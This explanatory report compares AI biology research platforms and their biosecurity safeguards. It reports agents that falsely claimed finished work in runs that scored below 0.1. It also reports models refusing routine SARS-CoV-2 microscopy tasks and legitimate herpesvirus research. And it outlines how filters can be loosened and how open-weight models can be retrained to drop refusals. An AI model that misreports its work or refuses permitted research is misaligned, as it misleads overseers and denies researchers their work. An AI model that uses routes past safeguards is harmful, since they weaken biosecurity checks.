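Microsoft Discovery is a cloud platform on which an organisation builds its own group of research agents. Microsoft made it available to all organisations on 2 June 2026 (Redmond Magazine, *Microsoft Discovery Hits GA*, 2026). In its launch post, Microsoft also introduced a desktop app, still in preview, which students and small laboratories can try with an account for GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant.

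Partners supply many of Microsoft's biology tools. Wiley sells an agent that searches more than a million life-science articles, and Causaly combines published biomedical evidence with a company's own knowledge. Microsoft gives no total for connected tools, and the number would vary between laboratories because customers can add their own models, databases and agents.

Microsoft warns in its guide to Discovery's limits that the platform may get worse at choosing the right tool as the number of available agents grows. It advises customers to keep only the relevant agents. The same problem led ToolUniverse's developers to give a model two operations instead of 600 tool descriptions.

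Microsoft is also connecting Discovery to automated equipment at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory so that agents can design, run and adjust biological experiments. In June, Microsoft said researchers would soon be able to plan an experiment in Discovery and run it in an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. Such a link would remove some of the practical difficulty that OpenAI described as a barrier to misuse, which would make the laboratory receiving the order an important place to check it.

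Microsoft published the guide while Discovery was in preview, so some details may have changed. At that stage the platform used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, among other models. Microsoft encrypts each customer's data, separates it from other customers' data and closes the platform to the public internet by default.

The guide prohibits any use for biological weapons, but the technical safeguards it describes are general. The default filters screen for violence, hate, sexual content, self-harm, jailbreaks and copyrighted material. Microsoft tested Discovery on copyright, harmful content, jailbreaks and whether answers matched their sources. The harmful-content tests may have included some biological questions, but biology was not a separate category.

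Customers can make the filters less strict, and those with managed accounts can turn them off if Microsoft approves. A vaccine company might welcome this, but the guide describes no review of the biological project, so the permission is different in kind from those Anthropic and OpenAI grant. Turning off Microsoft's filters would not remove the refusals that OpenAI trained into its models. The guide doesn't mention whether OpenAI's separate biology monitors, which would matter more than a filter for violent language, also apply on Microsoft's platform.

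### NVIDIA's BioNeMo Agent Toolkit

NVIDIA (2026) announced the BioNeMo Agent Toolkit on 23 June, which packages the company's biology software as skills that an agent can call. If a scientist asks for the structure of a protein, for example, the agent finds the matching skill, formats the inputs, runs the model and returns the structure for review.

In a post about Claude Science, NVIDIA lists software for genomics, single-cell analysis and chemistry, as well as biological models such as Evo 2, but doesn't give a total number of skills. The toolkit is open and works with any agent. NVIDIA said Anthropic and OpenAI were both integrating it (Semiconductor for You, 2026). VentureBeat's *Microsoft just launched an AI that discovered a new chemical* reported that Microsoft also planned to add NVIDIA's BioNeMo services to Discovery. Scientists who choose different companies' products may therefore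 run the same NVIDIA software.

The main benefit is speed. NVIDIA says one package cuts the first steps of an analysis of 1.3 million cells from 52 minutes to 25 seconds. An agent could then try several settings in the time one run used to take. The results aren't any more reliable, though, and NVIDIA advises checking low-confidence structures and filtering generated molecules before trusting them, according to MarkTechPost's *NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit Turns Biomolecular Models Into Callable Skills*. NVIDIA's hosted test servers are only for small-scale development, so a laboratory with a large project needs its own computing resources.

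NVIDIA's post doesn't mention any biological safeguards, so any checks would have to come from the model or product that uses the skills.

Developers of biological tools can partly guard against misuse by limiting access to trusted users or leaving dangerous data out of a model's training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may weaken both measures. An agent could help someone rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or retrain a model to restore what its developers had left out. The Forum describes this as a growing possibility, not something it has seen happen. If it is right, safeguards on individual tools will protect less as general models improve, and safety will depend more on the checks around those general models.

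### Makers of open-weight models

Scientists can use open-weight models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba with biological tools without a connector from those companies. Harvard's ToolUniverse works with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, and NVIDIA's skills work with any agent. However, scientists have to set up the combination themselves, and nobody checks the complete setup as Anthropic or OpenAI can with their own products.

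There is less public evidence on these companies' biological testing, and it is older. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven AI companies had reported about dangerous abilities. Anthropic had reported more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Claude Opus 4, Google DeepMind some for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DeepSeek none for R1.

That comparison dates from July 2025 and didn't include Moonshot or Alibaba. DeepSeek may also have run tests without publishing a report, and its later models may have restrictions. The only newer evidence is the September 2026 test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a routine laboratory question that Claude Opus 5.5 refused.

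Any of these companies could train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but people who run a published model themselves can retrain it to refuse less. The companies could still leave dangerous biology out of the training data, though the Frontier Model Forum's warning that missing abilities can be restored applies to general models too.

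## Company integrations and academic platforms compared, December 2026

Scientists can now use academic platforms and company products together. ToolUniverse runs inside Claude, and Anthropic backs the company that sells Biomni's commercial version. The two kinds of product still differ mainly in their access to private laboratory systems and in the checks on the model. It is hard to tell which produce better scientific results, because no independent test appears to have compared Claude Science or OpenAI's research plugin with an academic platform, although one has compared the companies' coding tools with Biomni.

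### Biomni and ToolUniverse since 2025

ToolUniverse had 211 tools in June 2025 and about 600 that September. *Claude Code*, a guide from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group that develops ToolUniverse, now gives the total as more than 1,000, though Anthropic's directory still lists 600. The software remains free and open source. With the plugin for Claude Code, a scientist can type an ordinary question about breast cancer mutations, and the plugin selects a suitable skill. Users can also install a fixed version, which helps a laboratory repeat an analysis a year later.

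Pluto Security, a security vendor, rates ToolUniverse as high risk because two of its tools run Python code and the package can install other software on demand. One tool restricts code to a list of allowed operations. The other runs it as a separate process, which doesn't by itself stop the code from accessing the user's files.

Biomni now comes in several versions. The free download is still the version its developers froze in April 2025. Phylo launched the commercial version, Biomni Lab, in February 2026 and announced $13.5 million in funding, led jointly by Andreessen Horowitz and "Menlo Ventures/Anthropic" (Phylo, 2026). Biomni Lab runs on Phylo's servers, where each session gets 16 processor cores, and Phylo recommends files under 10 GB. Charles University hosts another version on its computing cluster, so its researchers don't have to install Biomni themselves (Charles University,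 *Biomni Web on Chimera*).

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Phylo says more than 4,300 organisations have adopted the open-source project, including 18 of the 20 largest drug companies. "Adopted" could mean anything from one employee's download to daily use. The journal *Science* has published the Biomni paper, according to Phylo's *Research* page.

The warnings on Biomni's code page still don't cover biological misuse. A rule against such misuse would be hard to enforce in software that anyone can copy and edit, but Phylo could enforce one on its own servers.

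### The products side by side

| | Claude and Claude Science | OpenAI's plugins and GPT-Rosalind | Google's Science Skills | Biomni | ToolUniverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and databases | 60+ skills and connectors; 60+ databases | 50+ databases and tools | 30+ databases and tools | 150 tools, 105 packages, 59 databases | 1,000+ tools |
| Private systems | Benchling, 10x Genomics, Medidata and customers' own | Research plugin covers public sources; separate connectors reach services such as Google Drive | None announced | Local files; Biomni Lab's enterprise customers can add their own databases | Any the user connects |
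| Who may use it | Paying subscribers and some academics | Plugins: anyone with Codex; GPT-Rosalind: approved organisations | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Where code and data sit | Laboratory's machines; Anthropic receives what Claude reads | Codex or ChatGPT; OpenAI receives what the model reads | The user's chosen agent platform | User's computer or Phylo's servers | User's computer; large biology models run remotely |
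| Checks on individual tools | Administrators can block connector tools or require approval | Scientist approves the analysis plan in the Workbench | Some skills need an access key | Developers tested that each tool works | Software checks inputs; reviewers check results |
| Checks on the model | Classifiers, fallback and verified access | Filters on general models; vetting for GPT-Rosalind | Those of the chosen model | Those of the chosen model | Those of the chosen model |
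| Cost | Subscription, with free seats for some academics | Plugins free; Rosalind 5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens | Skills free; model use may cost extra | Software free; model use extra; Biomni Lab has its own plans | Software free; model use extra |

### Ten common resources

The totals in the first row count different things, so the next table instead compares the products' access to the resources biologists use most. "Yes" means published descriptions of the product mention the resource. "Likely" means the product covers that kind of data, but its general descriptions give only a total or a few examples.

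| Resource | Claude | OpenAI | Google | Biomni | ToolUniverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniProt (proteins) | Yes | Likely | Yes | Likely | Likely |
| Protein Data Bank (measured structures) | Likely | Likely | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
| Ensembl (genomes) | Yes | Likely | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
| ChEMBL (active compounds) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Likely | Yes |
| ClinVar (disease-related variants) | Likely | Likely | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
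| GEO (gene-activity datasets) | Likely | Likely | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
| PubMed (literature) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Likely | Yes |
| Reactome (biological pathways) | Likely | Likely | Unclear | Likely | Likely |
| Open Targets (drug targets) | Yes | Likely | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Benchling (lab notebook) | Yes | Not in the plugin | No connector announced | Not built in | Not built in |

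The first nine resources are public, and an agent that can write code and use the internet can usually query them without a connector. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* introduces the benchmark CompBioBench and reports results for three companies' coding agents, which started with almost no software and could fetch what they needed. OpenAI's Codex scored 83%, Google's Gemini CLI scored 82%, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 81%.

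AIPOCH's *Claude Science Review* similarly reports that Claude Science reproduced 14 figures from a breast cancer paper using two skills and no connector calls. AIPOCH makes a rival workbench, so it had no obvious reason to overstate Claude Science's abilities. A ready-made connector can still save time and prevent badly written queries, but the lack of one for a public database is a minor problem. The lack of a Benchling connector is a bigger problem because code alone can't get past a laboratory's login.

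### Specialist tools and private systems

Companies' expected lead in licensed or private systems is better supported than universities' expected lead in specialist tools.

ToolUniverse has by far the longest list of tools, even excluding the entries that only return documentation. But a Claude user can install all of it, and Claude Science can run specialised biology models such as Evo 2 and Boltz-2. ToolUniverse's longer list therefore gives scientists little reason to avoid a company product, though it matters more to those who want the tools without a particular company's model.

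AI companies have an advantage in connecting to private systems because Benchling, 10x Genomics and Medidata already share paying customers with them and have a reason to maintain the connections. The obstacle for universities is mostly commercial. ToolUniverse can connect to MCP servers, so a laboratory could try to add Benchling's server, if Benchling accepts the connection.

Phylo has added data from GeneCards, a database about human genes, to its product Biomni Lab, according to LabCritics' *Biomni Lab Adds GeneCards Data to Power Grounded Biomedical AI Queries*. This starts to close the gap, but users of the free Biomni don't automatically get data that Phylo arranges for Biomni Lab.

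The AI companies also lack access to some paywalled articles. Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that Jérôme Lecoq, one of the tool's first users, said it could not read paywalled papers. The Wiley connector supplies passages from some subscription articles, but a long review needs articles from many publishers.

### One dual-use request in three arrangements

Suppose a vaccine researcher has unpublished virus sequences and asks which differences between them might make a vaccine less effective. The answer could help update the vaccine, but also help someone trying to evade it.

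To use Claude Science with Opus 5.5, a researcher needs an account, and in a company an owner must first turn on the app. The code runs in a sandbox. A classifier checks the question and the material that Claude reads, and probably blocks the request. If it does, Opus 5 answers under looser safeguards, unless those block it too. Anthropic can keep a record and close the account if it finds misuse.

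If the researcher uses Biomni with Opus 5.5 instead, Biomni doesn't check whether the request is dangerous. Anthropic's classifier still does, but Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that, by default, a block through the API produces only a refusal. Anthropic also sees less of the work, because Biomni's code can compare thousands of sequences on the researcher's computer and print a ten-line result, and only the code and that result need to reach the model.

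When a laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own server, no AI company sees the request. The model may still refuse because of its training, but the researcher can retrain it or choose another.

| Check | Claude Science with Opus 5.5 | Biomni calling Opus 5.5 | Biomni with a local open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account with an AI company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sandbox | On by default | User has to set one up | User has to set one up |
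| Company's safety classifier | Yes | Yes, on what reaches the model | No |
| After a block | Opus 5 usually answers | Refusal, unless the user has set a fallback | No company block |
| Refusals from the model's training | Yes | Yes | Possible, but removable |
| Company records for finding misuse | Yes | Yes, unless Anthropic has agreed not to keep them | No |
| Laboratory's own biosafety review | If the institution requires it | If the institution requires it | If the institution requires it |

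The third arrangement also keeps the unpublished sequences private. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) suggests that open-weight models may suit sensitive data better, even though they complete fewer tasks. A hospital might choose a local model to protect its patients' privacy and lose the safety checks without intending to.

### Company coding tools against Biomni

The closest thing to an independent comparison is *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026), which tested microscopy analysis on 16 tasks rebuilt from published studies, such as counting cells and tracking bacteria. It compared six harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, runs its code and returns the results. All six used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and attempted every task three times. A score of 1 meant full agreement with the reference result.

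| Harness | Type | Mean score | Refused runs (of 48) | Mean if refusals count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | General | 0.65 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Codex | General | 0.64 | 3 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek Harness | General | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Biomni | Biology | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Agentic-J | Biology | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| CopilotJ | Biology | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Pan and colleagues left refused runs out of their averages. The last column instead gives Claude Code and Codex a zero for the one task they could not finish, which roughly halves their lead over Biomni. This figure is fairer for a scientist who needs every task done.

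Chance also had a large effect on scores. In 40% of cases, a harness's three attempts at the same task differed by more than 0.2, far more than the gap between Claude Code and Biomni. When Pan and colleagues took the best of the three attempts, five of the six harnesses scored within 0.04 of one another. A laboratory might therefore gain more from repeating an analysis than from switching products, if it can tell which attempt is right.

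In all four Claude Code runs that produced files but scored below 0.1, the agent's final message claimed that the work was complete. Biomni made the same claim in three of four such runs. A human expert's ratings of how well the agents had carried out their analyses did not predict whether the results were correct.

Microscopy tasks didn't suit Biomni well, since its developers had listed image inputs as future work. The companies' products were not in their usual form either. Claude Code normally runs Claude, and scored 0.63 with Opus 5. The test didn't include Claude Science, OpenAI's research plugin or ToolUniverse, so it supports only the conclusion that Biomni's biology tools gave it no overall advantage over general coding tools on these tasks.

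All six refusals came from a routine image-analysis task on where SARS-CoV-2 appears inside cells. Biomni completed the task with the same model. Codex received an explicit refusal, while Claude Code's runs ended in empty responses that Pan and colleagues interpreted as refusals. They didn't establish why the filters stopped only two of the six harnesses. A check on the model may not work the same way in every product that calls it.

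Other independent tests cover only one side of the comparison. *HeurekaBench* (2026) compared three academic agents on single-cell biology, all running Claude Sonnet 4. Biomni and BixBench-Agent did better than CellVoyager, which follows a more rigid sequence of steps. The ranking covers only the 40 of 100 questions that all three could run on.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) tested 12 general models on 97 long analyses totaling 662 steps. Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.57 out of 1, or 0.67 when it learned that an answer was wrong and could try again. These scores come from running all 12 models in OpenCode, a coding tool. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored within 0.02 of their OpenCode results when run in their own companies' tools. The most common mistake was returning far too many or too few results, often because the agent used its own statistical cut-offs instead of the ones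 in the instructions. *OmicsBench* didn't test an academic platform.

### Why company-run scores can't fill the gap

The missing comparison can't be pieced together from published scores, because the harness can change a result as much as the model does. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (*BioMedArena*, 2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BixBench, the bioinformatics benchmark OpenAI used for GPT-Rosalind. It scored 17.1% in the simplest set-up, 28.3% with one round of tool calls, and 35.6% when several complete attempts voted on the answer. If two companies each published one of these scores, the lowest and the highest, readers could easily think they came from different models.

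Companies also choose what to measure. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) reports that Biomni Lab led on two benchmarks. Phylo created one of them and selected a verified subset of the other. Its selection may well have removed faulty questions, but a rival might have chosen differently.

The result of a comparison by K-Dense, which sells its own research platform, depended heavily on the scoring rules. K-Dense gave its product and Claude Science 20 tasks from biology, climate science and other fields, and its product won overall, 67.8 points to 61.8. Claude Science scored slightly higher on scientific quality (55.3 of 75 points to 53.1) but far lower on whether someone else could reproduce and trace the work (6.4 of 25 points to 14.7).

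K-Dense gave reproducibility 25% of the total score. By K-Dense's own figures, Claude Science would have won if reproducibility had counted for less than about 8%. The 25% weight is defensible, since nobody can check work they can't reproduce. But the evaluator could see which platform had produced each result, and Claude Science ran on Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. K-Dense disclosed its conflict of interest, and it published the prompts, so an outsider could repeat the test.

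A fair comparison would run Claude Science, OpenAI's plugin, Biomni and ToolUniverse several times each on the same unpublished tasks, with graders who don't know which product did the work. It would test each product with a shared model, where possible, to measure what the tools add, and with its usual model to measure the performance a scientist would get.

### Restricting models when the tools are public

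If anyone can download ToolUniverse, it is reasonable to ask what Anthropic and OpenAI achieve by restricting their models.

The best argument for restrictions is still the one behind GPT-Rosalind, that tools don't supply judgement. Results from *BiomniBench*, Phylo's benchmark of 100 data analyses, are consistent with that argument. Agents reliably cited real sources but were weak at choosing methods and interpreting the biology.

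*OpenBioRQ* (2026) also offers some evidence that, on open-ended questions, the model matters more than its access to databases. On 656 unsolved biomedical questions, the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did at least as well without tools as with them, and it scored slightly higher without them on citing real evidence (19.3 versus 17.1). However, this result covers only one model, and Biomni's much better scores on database lookups show that tools help with some work.

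The argument against restrictions is that people can also download capable models. On BiomniBench, open-weight models scored within a few points of the leading restricted ones. In the microscopy tests, DeepSeek's V4-Flash reached 80% of the best configuration's score at 2% of the cost. Constantinides and Quick found that unmodified open-weight models consistently answered their biology questions. A determined person whom Claude refuses can therefore connect the same public tools to another model and continue.

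Much of the burden of biosecurity restrictions falls on honest researchers. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours with Claude Science, told Mackenzie that Claude had refused some of his team's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours. Francis understood the caution but found the restrictions too stifling, since the team's work had nothing to do with biosecurity.

However, agents with similar average scores can differ widely on difficult work. Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 were within two points of one another on CompBioBench overall, but scored 59%, 49% and 69% respectively on its hardest questions. Open-weight models could likewise match Claude on routine analyses and still be much less useful for a difficult and dangerous project, a possibility that none of these benchmarks tests.

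The case for restrictions is therefore weakest for routine work such as microscopy or sample preparation, where a block mostly inconveniences the user. It is stronger for difficult dual-use work, but only if the restricted models are much better at it than open-weight models. A government institute could test this by giving an unfiltered Claude or GPT model and the best open-weight model the same risky tasks and public tools. If the gap were large, the restrictions would at least be useful until open-weight models caught up.
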